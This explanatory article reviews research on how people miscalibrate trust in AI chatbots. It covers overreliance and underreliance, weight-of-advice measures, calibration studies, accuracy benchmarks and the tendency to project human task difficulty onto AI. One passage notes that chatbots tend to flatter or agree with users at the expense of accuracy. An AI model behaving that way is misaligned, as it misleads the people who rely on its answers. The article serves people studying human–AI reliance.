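# Miscalibrated trust in AI: why people overestimate its competence and underestimate its influence

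## What does it mean to trust an AI too much?

Miscalibrated trust in artificial intelligence (AI) is a mismatch between how much a person trusts an AI system and how well the system performs. People may follow answers they should have rejected or reject answers that would have helped them. Engineers and psychologists first studied the problem in autopilots, alarms and factory controls. More recent work concerns chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs). These AI systems learn from text and answer in ordinary language.

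Suppose a tenant wants to leave his flat and asks a chatbot how much notice he owes the landlord. He vaguely remembers that it was two months. The chatbot answers, in a clear and friendly paragraph, that one month is enough. He gives one month's notice, but the lease requires two, so he pays a month's rent on an empty flat. When a friend asks why he let a chatbot decide, he says he thought it over and decided for himself.

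The tenant may have made three errors. He may have overestimated how often chatbots get tenancy questions right. He may also have overestimated how well he handled the matter with the AI's help, including whether he would have noticed a bad answer. Finally, he may have underestimated the AI's influence, since he went from two months to one because of what he read but now remembers the decision as his own.

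A person can make one of these errors without making the others. She may know that a chatbot is wrong one time in five and still wrongly believe that she catches most of its mistakes. Or she may take excellent advice and forget that she took it. This does no harm at the time, but it may later, because someone who thinks she reached a conclusion alone has no reason to check its source. She may even count the chatbot's agreement as a second opinion when her own opinion came from the chatbot. Experiments have found people making each of these errors, though not in every setting.

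### Trust and reliance

Trust is the belief that an AI will be right or helpful, together with a willingness to depend on it. Reliance is acting on the AI's output, whatever one believes about it. Influence is the difference between the judgment a person makes with the AI and the one they would have made without it. The tenant relied on the chatbot when he sent his notice, and the missing month was the result of its influence. Calibration is how closely confidence in something matches how often it turns out right. Someone who expects a chatbot to be right four times in five is well calibrated if it is right that often.

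A questionnaire about trust can't fully measure reliance, because trust "guides, but does not completely determine" it, as Lee and See write in their 2004 review, *Trust in automation*. An operator may trust a machine but not use it because there is no time to engage it, or because engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People also rely on a system to save time or reduce their workload, as Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, so someone with a deadline in an hour may use a chatbot she doesn't trust much.

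A trust rating is also a single number that covers many decisions. Two users can both give a chatbot seven out of ten while one follows mostly its good answers and the other follows good and bad alike. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that checked people's reliance against correct answers, and concludes that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI in the right cases. The rating is a rough measure even of what a person believes. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) cautions that a person whose rating stays the same after she watches the AI fail may have kept her opinion, or may have changed it too little to bother entering a new number.

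### From autopilots to chatbots

The vocabulary for this subject comes from research on automation. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". They used "abuse" for cases where designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people who work alongside the machine. They observed that disuse commonly starts with false alarms, often because designers overlooked how rare the dangerous event is. If a fault occurs once in a thousand checks, a detector that never misses it but also goes off in 1% of the harmless cases will sound about eleven times in those thousand checks, and ten of those alarms will be false. An operator who then starts ignoring the alarm is making an understandable mistake.

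Lee and See described trust as poorly calibrated when it doesn't match what a machine can do. They called it "overtrust" when people trust the machine too much and "distrust" when they trust it too little. In one case of overtrust, pilots relied on an autopilot and did not take over as it crashed their Airbus A320. In another, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Distrust occurred in paper mills, where some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

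They also named two finer properties of trust, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how much a person's trust changes with the machine's capability; when it is poor, large differences in capability produce only small differences in trust. Specificity is whether a person trusts a particular part or function of the machine rather than the machine as a whole. Both matter a good deal for chatbots, because a user whose trust in a chatbot is right on average may still not know which answers to doubt.

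An autopilot has a limited range of functions, but a chatbot will answer questions on tenancy law, chest pain and poetry in the same even tone. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that this breadth can create an illusion of competence at everything. They add that its answers may be partly right, or may concern matters such as a relationship, where there is no definitive answer. Machines that converse also bring two complications of their own. People tend to attribute human traits such as understanding or care to them (anthropomorphism), and chatbots tend to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy (sycophancy). In *Understanding, Mitigating, and Leveraging Cognitive Biases to Calibrate Trust*, Pareek, Boonprakong and colleagues (2026) contrast the terse predictions of older systems with the fluent and seemingly confident prose of current ones. Professional training does not always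 protect people from trusting AI too much. Ibrahim and colleagues cite a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly included six cases that an LLM had invented.

This literature often uses three terms for people's leanings towards or away from machines. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Algorithm aversion is giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine, and algorithm appreciation is giving it more weight for the same reason.

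The experiments behind the last two are easier to reconcile than the ideas themselves, which writers have sometimes treated as rival theories of human nature. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) asked people to predict from application files how well business students had done. Some participants first saw a statistical model make 15 such predictions, each followed by the true result. All participants then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would decide their bonus. Those who had watched the model make predictions, and therefore mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. The paper suggests that a driver who forgives himself for choosing a bad route may give up on a GPS that makes the same mistake.

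Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that lay people usually gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. They also noted a result in the earlier paper by Dietvorst and colleagues that others citing it had missed. Participants who had not seen the model err chose it more often than they chose themselves. The aversion in that paper was therefore a reaction to seeing mistakes, and the paper's results don't support the idea that people avoid algorithms in general.

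### Measuring influence

To find out how far advice moves a person, a researcher needs to know where the person stood before. The usual experiment therefore has three steps. The participant answers a question, sees the advice, and answers again. Psychologists call this the judge–advisor system, and for numerical answers it yields a simple measure:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

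Suppose a woman estimates that 40 of every 100 households in her town own a dog. An AI's estimate is 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of the 20 points between her first estimate and the AI's, so the weight she gave the advice is 15/20, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means she adopted it completely.

Logg and colleagues used this measure when they asked 202 people to guess a stranger's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound off. Participants who believed the advice came from an algorithm weighted it at 0.45 on average, compared with 0.30 among those who believed it came from other people. Only the label can account for this difference.

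Whether a weight of 0.75 is too much depends on how good the advice is, which the formula doesn't measure. If the person and the adviser are equally accurate and err independently, she does best to average the two estimates, which means a weight of 0.5. People generally give advice less weight than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 people and found that they moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality.

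The best weight rises if the adviser is more accurate than the person. The weight that makes the final answer most accurate is H² / (H² + A²), where H and A are the typical sizes (standard deviations) of the person's and the AI's errors. This formula assumes that the errors are independent and that neither party leans consistently high or low. An AI whose errors are half the size of the woman's deserves a weight of 4/5, or 0.8, so a weight of 0.75 would have been slightly too low.

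The measure is undefined when the advice matches the initial answer, because the formula divides by zero, even though such agreement may well make a person more confident. It also requires a first answer, which people who go straight to a chatbot never form. To study them, researchers need a comparison group that works without the AI, which shows the AI's average influence but not which individuals it swayed. In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 of the 22 papers had participants answer before they saw the advice.

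### A hundred cases

Many decisions are choices between options rather than estimates. For these, researchers count two kinds of failure. Overreliance is following AI output that is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting AI output that is right. For example, a user might face 100 two-option questions with help from an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| | User follows the AI | User rejects the AI | Total |
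|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 16 | 4 | 20 |

She rejects 4 of the 80 right answers, so her underreliance is 5%. She follows 16 of the 20 wrong ones, so her overreliance is 80%. With only two options, rejecting a wrong answer means picking the right one, so her score is 76 + 4 = 80. The AI alone would also have scored 80.

Whether an overreliance rate of 80% means she did badly depends on how well she would have done without the AI. Suppose she answered every question before seeing the AI's answer and got 70 right: 60 of the 80 that the AI also got right, and 10 of the 20 that it got wrong. The AI's advice then changed 22 of her answers, 16 for the better and 6 for the worse. She followed the AI 92 times in all and got ten more questions right than she had on her own.

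A more sceptical user might do worse. If he follows 64 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, his overreliance falls to 50%, his underreliance rises to 20%, and his score drops to 74. Right answers outnumber wrong ones four to one, so each percentage point of underreliance lowers his score four times as much as a point of overreliance. With two options, rejecting an answer helps only if the AI is more likely wrong than right on that question. A user who can't tell when this is so should follow all 100 answers. Her overreliance would then be 100%, but no other policy available to her would do better.

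High reliance is not in itself an error. The woman in the table had poor resolution. She followed 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones, and her eight rejections split evenly between the two, so they did not improve her score. If she had followed the same 76 right answers but rejected 12 of the wrong ones, she would have scored 88. Whether she trusted the AI too much depends on whether she had, or could easily have got, the information to do that.

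A score out of 100 also counts every mistake equally, even though some do more harm than others. One wrong answer about a drug dose can outweigh many right ones about spelling, and the risk of it can justify checks that would otherwise waste time. It was reasonable for the tenant to ask a chatbot, but he had his lease in a drawer and a month's rent at stake, so he had good reason to spend five minutes reading the lease, however accurate the chatbot usually was.

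Underreliance seems to get less attention than it should. Of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis examined, 13 measured overreliance separately and 8 measured underreliance. *The Decision to Verify* (2026), a paper on searching for information with chatbots, warns that underreliance can do as much harm as overreliance.

Researchers also disagree about what counts as overreliance. In 10 of her 16 failures, the woman in the table had already picked the wrong option before the AI agreed with her. The older definition counts all 16 as overreliance. A newer one, which Raees and Papangelis trace to work from 2023, counts only cases where the person began with the right answer and could have kept it. She began with the right answer in 10 cases and abandoned it in 6, so her overreliance rate for the same behaviour becomes 60%. This narrower figure is closer to a measure of influence.

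Readers therefore need to know the denominator behind a published percentage. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of quiz teams that each played with two AIs, used the narrow count. The AIs misled teams in only 1.7% of the cases in which the team was right at first (overreliance), and teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities for help (underreliance). Both rates depended heavily on whether the AIs agreed. Overreliance rose above 10% when both AIs gave the same wrong answer, and underreliance reached 64.5% when one of them gave the same wrong answer as the team.

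## Do people overestimate how accurate AI is?

People often overestimate how accurate AI is, but they underestimate it on some tasks. Measuring the error requires comparing how often people expect the AI to be right with how often it is right on the same questions. Surveys usually measure only people's expectations. The most detailed study to measure both found that people overestimated the AI, but it used models from 2024 or earlier and questions on which those models had unusually low confidence.

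### Confidence in single answers

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues tested 301 people in the United States. Each participant saw 40 questions, each with an LLM's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that the answer was correct. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM2 answered four-option exam questions on subjects such as physics and world history. A small version of OpenAI's GPT-4o gave short answers to trivia questions. The researchers expected most participants to know little about the exam subjects and therefore to have to rely on what the model wrote.

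The researchers also measured each model's internal confidence, which chatbot users don't normally see. An LLM assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. For the exam questions, the researchers rescaled the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D to add up to one. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true". In an illustration from the paper, the model's confidence in answer C is 46%, while someone who has read its explanation is 95% sure.

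They then measured how far confidence strayed from accuracy. They sorted the answers into bands by confidence, found the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the differences, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a woman answers 40 questions. She is 90% sure of 30 answers and gets 18 of them right, and she is 60% sure of the other 10 and gets 6 right. Her confidence is 30 points too high in the first group and matches her accuracy in the second. The first group makes up three quarters of her answers, so her calibration error is 0.75 × 0.30, or 0.225.

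A separate measure, discrimination, is the chance that she is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect judgment would score 1.

| Model | Accuracy on these questions | Calibration error, model | Calibration error, people | Discrimination, model | Discrimination, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
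| PaLM2 | 50% | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (small version) | 63% | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

On the exam questions, people were miscalibrated mainly because they were highly confident in answers that were often wrong. They were also poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. The models' internal confidence scores distinguished them much better, so the explanations left out information that would have helped the reader.

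After rating each exam answer, participants answered the question themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's answer. Participants using GPT-3.5 got 51% right, compared with 52% for the model alone. When participants chose a different answer from the model's, they were right 33% of the time, while the models were right on 39% of those questions. Following the model was therefore reasonable for these participants, even though they were far too confident that its answers were correct.

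People also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra words did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. In a second set of experiments, Steyvers and colleagues had the models write explanations at three lengths, with three degrees of stated certainty. GPT-3.5's long explanations were typically 115 words and its short ones 34, while the briefest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People's confidence rose with each increase in length, but discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none.

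People took notice when a model wrote that it was not sure. When the researchers reanalysed only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, calibration error fell for all three models, for example from 0.26 to 0.15 with GPT-3.5, and discrimination rose to between 0.65 and 0.69. They had tuned the matching rule on the same data, which somewhat inflates the improvement, although they report that other settings made little difference. Participants could now see which answers to doubt, but their own answers to the exam questions did not improve because they didn't know enough to replace the doubtful ones.

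The trivia result is weak evidence that people think too highly of GPT-4o in ordinary use, because the questions were harder for the model than usual. To cover all levels of model confidence evenly, the researchers included many more low-confidence questions than a random sample would contain. The small version of GPT-4o got 85% right in a sample of 5,000 trivia questions, but only 63% of the 336 in the experiment. Someone who knew the 85% figure and gave it as the chance that each answer was right would have had a calibration error of 0.22, which is worse than the participants' 0.17.

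This objection is much weaker for the exam questions. GPT-3.5 scored 63% on the full set and 55% on the selection, and PaLM2 scored 51% and 50%. A person who gave the full-set score every time would have been off by eight points with GPT-3.5 and one with PaLM2, while the participants' errors were 26 and 29 points.

Users tend to be more optimistic about their ability to spot mistakes. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), a qualitative study of ChatGPT users, most participants thought they could generally tell when an answer was accurate, especially on familiar subjects. One judged by whether the chatbot had phrased something in "a weird way". The study did not check these beliefs against the chatbot's actual accuracy, and the discrimination scores above give some reason to doubt them. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly had almost the same calibration error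 as everyone else. Still, people presumably find it easier to notice a mistake in something they are already researching than to rate 40 unfamiliar exam answers.

People can also overestimate how much an AI helps them. In a 2025 field experiment by the evaluation group METR, experienced programmers expected AI tools to make them more than 20% faster. They took longer with the tools than without, and afterwards still believed they had saved time (cited in Qi and Wang, 2026, *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*).

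### When people trust machines too little

Participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues rated answers without learning which were correct. This may explain much of the apparent conflict between these results and those of Dietvorst and colleagues, who found algorithm aversion in people who had watched a statistical model make mistakes. Logg and colleagues found algorithm appreciation in people who had seen no such mistakes.

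People who get no feedback seem to judge a machine by its reputation and by how it presents its answers, which often leads them to trust it too much. Once they see it make mistakes, they may trust it too little. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, since the experiments also used different tasks and machines, and statistical forecasts don't come with the written justifications that chatbots often give. Chatbot users usually fall somewhere in between, because they find out about some errors and miss others. Some of the ChatGPT users in *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* expected high accuracy at first and grew cautious after they noticed mistakes.

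Workplace research has also found people trusting AI both too little and too much. Qi and Wang's review describes retail managers who did not always follow a system's revenue-maximising price recommendations because they did not trust it. Some of these refusals may have been sensible, since a shop manager can know things about local customers that are missing from the software's data. The review also reports that doctors' use of an AI assistant depended on how capable and transparent it was, and that wrong AI output misled some radiologists into errors they would not otherwise have made.

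People can hold a mistaken opinion of a machine for a long time because they often don't see the evidence that would correct it. Qi and Wang cite a theoretical paper by De Véricourt and Gurkan, which finds that people who supervise a machine may never learn whether it is better than they are. Suppose a doctor overrules an AI that recommends a biopsy. If nobody does the biopsy, she may not find out that the AI was right, so she has no new reason to trust it next time. A colleague who accepts every "all clear" from the same AI may not find out when it is wrong, because any patients he mistakenly sends home get a corrected diagnosis much later, if at all.

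### Distrust in surveys

Surveys show that people can speak poorly of AI and still use it. In a 2025 survey by the software company GoTo, which Qi and Wang cite, 62% of employees considered AI significantly overhyped, while 86% said they were not using AI tools to their full potential. If the same employees answered both questions, at least 48% of them must have thought both that AI was overhyped and that they could be getting more out of it.

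A 2026 survey by WalkMe, which sells software that helps employees use other software, found that 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools in the previous month and done a task by hand. Another 33% had not used AI at all. WalkMe has a commercial interest in the idea that workers underuse technology, and the answers may also have innocent explanations. A worker who bypassed AI once in the month may have used it on all the other days, and the task she did by hand may have been one that AI does badly.

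Neither survey measures calibration. "Overhyped" compares AI with its publicity, so an employee who thinks AI is advertised as perfect can call a tool overhyped and still expect it to be right nine times in ten. If the tool is right that often, his expectation is well calibrated. People may also distrust AI for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as privacy or fear for their jobs. Researchers could test calibration by asking people how many of 100 specific questions a named model would answer correctly, then giving the model those questions.

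### A moving target

Even a sound estimate of an AI's accuracy can soon be out of date. In November 2025 the testing firm Artificial Analysis introduced AA-Omniscience, a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields that include law, health and software (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). At the launch, all but three models were more likely to give a false answer than a correct one (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A year later Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% correctly, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*). Someone who still relies on the 2025 results will now underestimate the best models.

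Old doubts about AI in mathematics are even further out of date. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists a 2026 formalisation of the generalised Riemann hypothesis among the recent successes of LLMs. The hypothesis extends a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, and the formalisation uses Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Kelly and colleagues then ask how reliably the same generation of models can do things most people find easy.

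Kelly and colleagues at Google built a test of 544 questions, in 136 groups of four close variants. One question is how many of the front coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers kept a group only if at least three of four people solved its original question and at least one model got that question wrong at least once. The test therefore shows where models fail on easy tasks, but its scores don't measure the error rate a typical user will meet.

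The five best of the 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also calculated how often a model would get all four questions in a group right on four tries each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 86% on this measure. If a model was right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all 16 answers right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The actual figures are higher because errors cluster on particular questions, some of which a model gets wrong on every try.

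A user would find it hard to predict which questions those are. When one of the twelve best models made any mistake in a group, it usually did so on only one of the four questions and answered the other three correctly every time. Someone who sees an AI count correctly in one picture of mugs may therefore overestimate how much that tells her about the next picture.

Mistakes in visual perception, such as miscounting objects or misjudging their position, accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Models also tended to get different kinds of questions wrong than people did. They almost always solved logical deduction problems, which people got wrong most often, but were weak at counting objects and reading text in pictures, which people did well. This can mislead users because, as MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* explains, people form beliefs about an LLM's abilities in much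 the same way as they do about another person's.

How well AI handles pictures depends on the task. *GestaltBench* (2026) tested whether models can recognise a whole figure from scattered visual cues. Three models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, scored between 18% and 30% on a set of 60 items on which two people averaged 67%. But on one of the benchmark's twelve kinds of task, the best model scored 88% and people averaged 71%.

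The results of Kelly and colleagues also don't show that people are more reliable than the best models at these tasks. Individual people got 91% of the original questions right without calculators or other aids, but they weren't asked to give 16 correct answers in a row. A user who did all the questions herself might well make more mistakes than the AI, but she can easily see when it has miscounted the mugs in a picture. An error in an unfamiliar proof is harder to catch.

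How much to trust a model's answers also depends on what it does when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis measures this with a hallucination rate. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, this is the share it answers wrongly rather than partially or not at all. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate at 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. Artificial Analysis gives a rate of 4% for both Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort.

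A rate of 59% means that a model gave wrong answers to 59% of the questions it did not get right, not that 59% of its answers were wrong. If two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly, the one with a rate of 59% gives about 18 wrong answers to the remaining 30, and the one with a rate of 4% gives about one. When the first model gives a full answer, it is right about 80% of the time, compared with about 98% for the second. A user who switches from the second model to the first and still expects 98% of full answers to be right will overestimate its accuracy by 18 points, even though both models got the same number of questions right. A low rate does not show that a model can answer many questions correctly either, since a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

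A user could ask the model how sure it is, but its answer would probably be too confident. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), models' stated confidence averaged 88%, but they were right 79% of the time, and their overconfidence grew as the questions got harder.

### Which error costs more

Overestimating and underestimating an AI by the same amount can have different consequences as the AI improves. Qi and Wang show this with a mathematical model of a worker who has limited time and decides how much effort to put into each project. If he overestimates the AI, he may cut his own effort so much that his total output of good work falls as the AI improves. If he underestimates it, his output still grows, but more slowly than it could.

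A simplified example shows how this happens. A man has 40 hours a week to turn an AI's drafts into finished reports. If he spends two hours on each, he corrects every error and produces 20 good reports. If he spends one hour on each, he finishes 40, but only the ones the AI got right are good. Assuming bad reports do no harm, he should switch to the quicker method once the AI gets more than half its drafts right.

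Suppose he always overestimates the AI's accuracy by 20 percentage points. He then stops checking carefully when its real accuracy passes 30%, and his output drops from 20 good reports a week to about 12. He is worse off with the improved AI until its accuracy reaches 50%, when his output returns to 20. If he instead underestimates its accuracy by 20 points, he keeps checking carefully until it passes 70%. By then he could have been producing 28 good reports a week instead of 20, but improvements in the AI never reduce his output.

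## Why do people misjudge which tasks AI can do?

People often misjudge which tasks an AI can do because they assume that the same tasks are hard or easy for AI as for people. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this human projection. The assumption works well for judging people. If a new colleague sorts out a company's tax accounts, his manager can assume he can also add up a restaurant bill. If he gets the bill wrong, she has good reason not to trust him with the accounts. Both inferences are risky with an AI, because it can get the bill wrong and still do the accounts well.

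### How projection works

Dreyfuss and Raux's model has two parts. In the first, which they call the ability model, an observer assumes that a person or an AI has a single level of ability in a field such as maths, and that each task has a single level of difficulty. The chance of success rises with ability and falls with difficulty. The observer can see how difficult a task is, but she has to infer ability from successes and failures, using Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability from evidence.

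The second part is the projection itself. The observer knows how difficult a task is for people, but not how difficult it is for the AI, so she lets the first stand in for the second:

perceived difficulty for AI = λ × difficulty for people + (1 − λ) × true difficulty for AI

The weight λ is 0 for someone who doesn't project and 1 for someone who assumes a task is as hard for AI as it is for humans.

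Suppose a woman who projects fully is trying out a new AI. She thinks it is equally likely to be able or weak. She assumes that an able AI solves 95% of easy tasks and 80% of hard ones, and that a weak AI solves 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. The table shows what she would conclude after seeing one result.

| What she sees | Chance that the AI is able | Expected success on easy tasks | Expected success on hard tasks |
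|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 87.5% | 50% |
| Success on an easy task | 54% | 88% | 53% |
| Success on a hard task | 80% | 92% | 68% |
| Failure on an easy task | 20% | 83% | 32% |

An easy success hardly changes her opinion, because both types usually manage easy tasks. But an able AI solves hard tasks four times as often as a weak one, so after a hard success the chance that the AI is able rises to 80%, and she now expects it to solve 92% of easy tasks (0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80%). A weak AI fails easy tasks four times as often as an able one, so an easy failure lowers the share of hard tasks she expects it to solve from 50% to 32%.

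With these numbers, seeing the AI fail a hard task would lower her expectations just as much as seeing it fail an easy one, because a weak AI is four times as likely as an able one to fail either kind. Dreyfuss and Raux therefore also have to assume that a failure is stronger evidence of a weak AI when the task is easy, and that a success is stronger evidence of an able one when the task is hard. If the able type solved 98% of easy tasks instead of 95%, a weak AI would be ten times as likely to fail one. Failure on an easy task would then cut her expectation for hard tasks to 25%, while failure on a hard task would still cut it to 32%.

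Suppose the AI actually solves 82% of both easy and hard tasks. After seeing it solve one hard task, the woman expects it to solve 92% of easy tasks, which is ten points too high. After seeing it fail one easy task, she expects it to solve 32% of hard tasks, which is 50 points too low. A failure is some evidence that the AI is worse than she thought, but if its success is unrelated to how hard people find a task, she should lower her expectations by the same amount whether the failed task is easy or hard for people.

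### Expectations about maths problems

Dreyfuss and Raux gave the August 2023 version of ChatGPT 3.5 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests. They measured each problem's difficulty for humans by the share of adults who got it wrong. ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems and the average adult solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success was unrelated to how hard people found a problem. It failed roughly one problem in five at every level of difficulty, so it did worse than people on the problems they found easiest.

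In the first experiment, 911 people each saw ten of the problems. They answered each one and then estimated the chance that ChatGPT had got it right. Another 222 people did the same for a randomly chosen person. Neither group was told about the other, so the instructions gave them no reason to compare people with machines. For each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of adults who failed a problem, estimates fell by about 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Accurate estimates for ChatGPT would barely have fallen.

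On average, participants expected ChatGPT to be right 80% of the time, almost exactly its real score. But they overestimated it on the easiest problems, where they expected about 90%, and underestimated it on the hardest, where they expected 65%.

Participants also drew the inferences the model predicts. Each saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem, then revised an earlier estimate for a different, hard problem. In the researchers' regressions, a success on a very hard problem raised estimates about 13 points more than a success on a very easy one. A failure on a very easy problem lowered estimates about 5 points more than a failure on a hard one.

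The slope may be gentler for ChatGPT because people project only partly or, as Dreyfuss and Raux suggest, because they think machines are better at maths in general. Among the tenth of participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope was 3.5 points, nearly the same as for ChatGPT.

An earlier experiment gives some support to partial projection. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 online workers answered sets of 12 trivia questions. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of either another person or an AI. Among workers who never learned the real scores, those who thought they had done badly on a set also expected less of the other person, but expectations of the AI were much the same however well workers thought they had done. Difficulty for oneself isn't quite the same as difficulty for people in general,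 but the result suggests that people don't simply treat an AI as another person.

### One ability or many?

Under the ability model, an AI that is good at one thing in a field should also be good at the rest. Kelly, Kumar and colleagues tested how far people extend this assumption across subjects, using questions on art history, video games, cities and maths. They matched the AIs to human partners with similar accuracy on each topic. Participants still expected an AI's abilities on the four topics to be more closely linked than a person's, even after seeing the real scores.

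This misled them when the AI was weak. After the first round of feedback, workers lowered their estimates on all four topics, even though they had initially underestimated the AI on maths and video games. They learned something about its strengths and weaknesses, but after 16 sets their estimates for the different topics were still too close together. Workers paired with a strong AI still rated it about 0.6 points out of 12 higher than an equally accurate person. The study used older language models and took place in January 2023, when few people had much experience with chatbots.

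Believing that AI has a single level of ability across all tasks can lead people to use it for everything or for nothing. Someone who sees AI beat people on hard problems concludes that it is more able than people, and so expects it to beat them on easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, for a person who fully projects human difficulty onto AI, using it for only one of two kinds of task is never a stable policy, even when it is the best one. Never using AI is always stable, because a person who doesn't try it gets no evidence that she is wrong.

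They tested this with two sets of maths problems. People solved 78% of the easy set and 23% of the hard set, while the AI solved 66% of both, so it was best to give the easy problems to people and the hard ones to the AI. Each of 117 participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to a person or the AI, and saw whether their choice had succeeded. The participants then made one final choice, covering ten problems of each kind.

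About half the participants saw an AI named Morgan, with a human-like logo and sample answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. The others saw a "black box" that the instructions described without any human references. In the final choice, 34% of the Morgan group used the AI for everything, compared with 15% of the black box group. The share who chose the best policy was 55% with Morgan and 73% with the black box.

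The gap in using AI for everything stayed about the same when the researchers adjusted for people's initial expectations of the AI, which were lower with the black box. A larger first sample of 309 people showed the same kind of drop, but they did not make the best choice more often. The researchers think many of those participants had not realised which set was harder for people, so for the second sample they labelled the sets "grade school" and "high school".

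Using the AI for everything was a fairly small mistake here. The AI would have solved an average of 13.2 of the 20 final problems, compared with 14.4 under the best policy. Refusing the AI altogether would have been much worse, since people would have solved only 10.1 on their own.

But people don't carry every result over to every other task. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of how people generalise, using questions from 79 tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed LLM was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise their estimates. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't change their estimates. The researchers therefore trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs more likely to change people's minds, and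 used more of those.

BERT's predictions suggest which questions people treat as related. A wrong answer about chemistry affects what they expect on a question about metabolism, while a right answer about a television sitcom does not affect what they expect on arithmetic. BERT's average predicted chance that people will change their expectations is 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. A right answer to a basic question about colour does little to raise expectations on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer is more likely to change them, which closely fits the ability model.

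The findings on linked abilities and on unrelated questions may differ because people had different amounts of evidence. A single answer about a sitcom is weak evidence about arithmetic, whereas workers in the trivia experiment saw the same AI's scores on whole sets of questions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) also reports that beliefs about an AI carry over from one task to another.

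Vafa and colleagues point out that these generalisations can make a more capable model less useful. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while a second can also do multivariable calculus but not the simpler single-variable kind. A student who tries the first may learn to use it only for arithmetic, where it is always right. If she sees the second do multivariable calculus, she may trust it with all her maths. If she then asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it will get a third of them wrong.

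Their evidence that this happens with real models is weaker. They compared people's expectations with how eight LLMs performed. For a user who relies on a model whenever she thinks it is more likely right than wrong, GPT-4 matched expectations best. For a user who must be 99% sure, GPT-4 matched them worst, but only slightly, scoring 0.379 against the best model's 0.392. At that setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers a model gets wrong, and people doubted them about equally for all eight models. The expectations were also BERT's estimates, not the judgments of people who had used each model.

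### When projection leads to too little trust

Projection can also put people off an AI that would have helped them. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to a library of answers that human staff have checked. When it fails, it usually gives a sound answer to a different question. A parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Neither answer helps, but a person could more easily make the first mistake.

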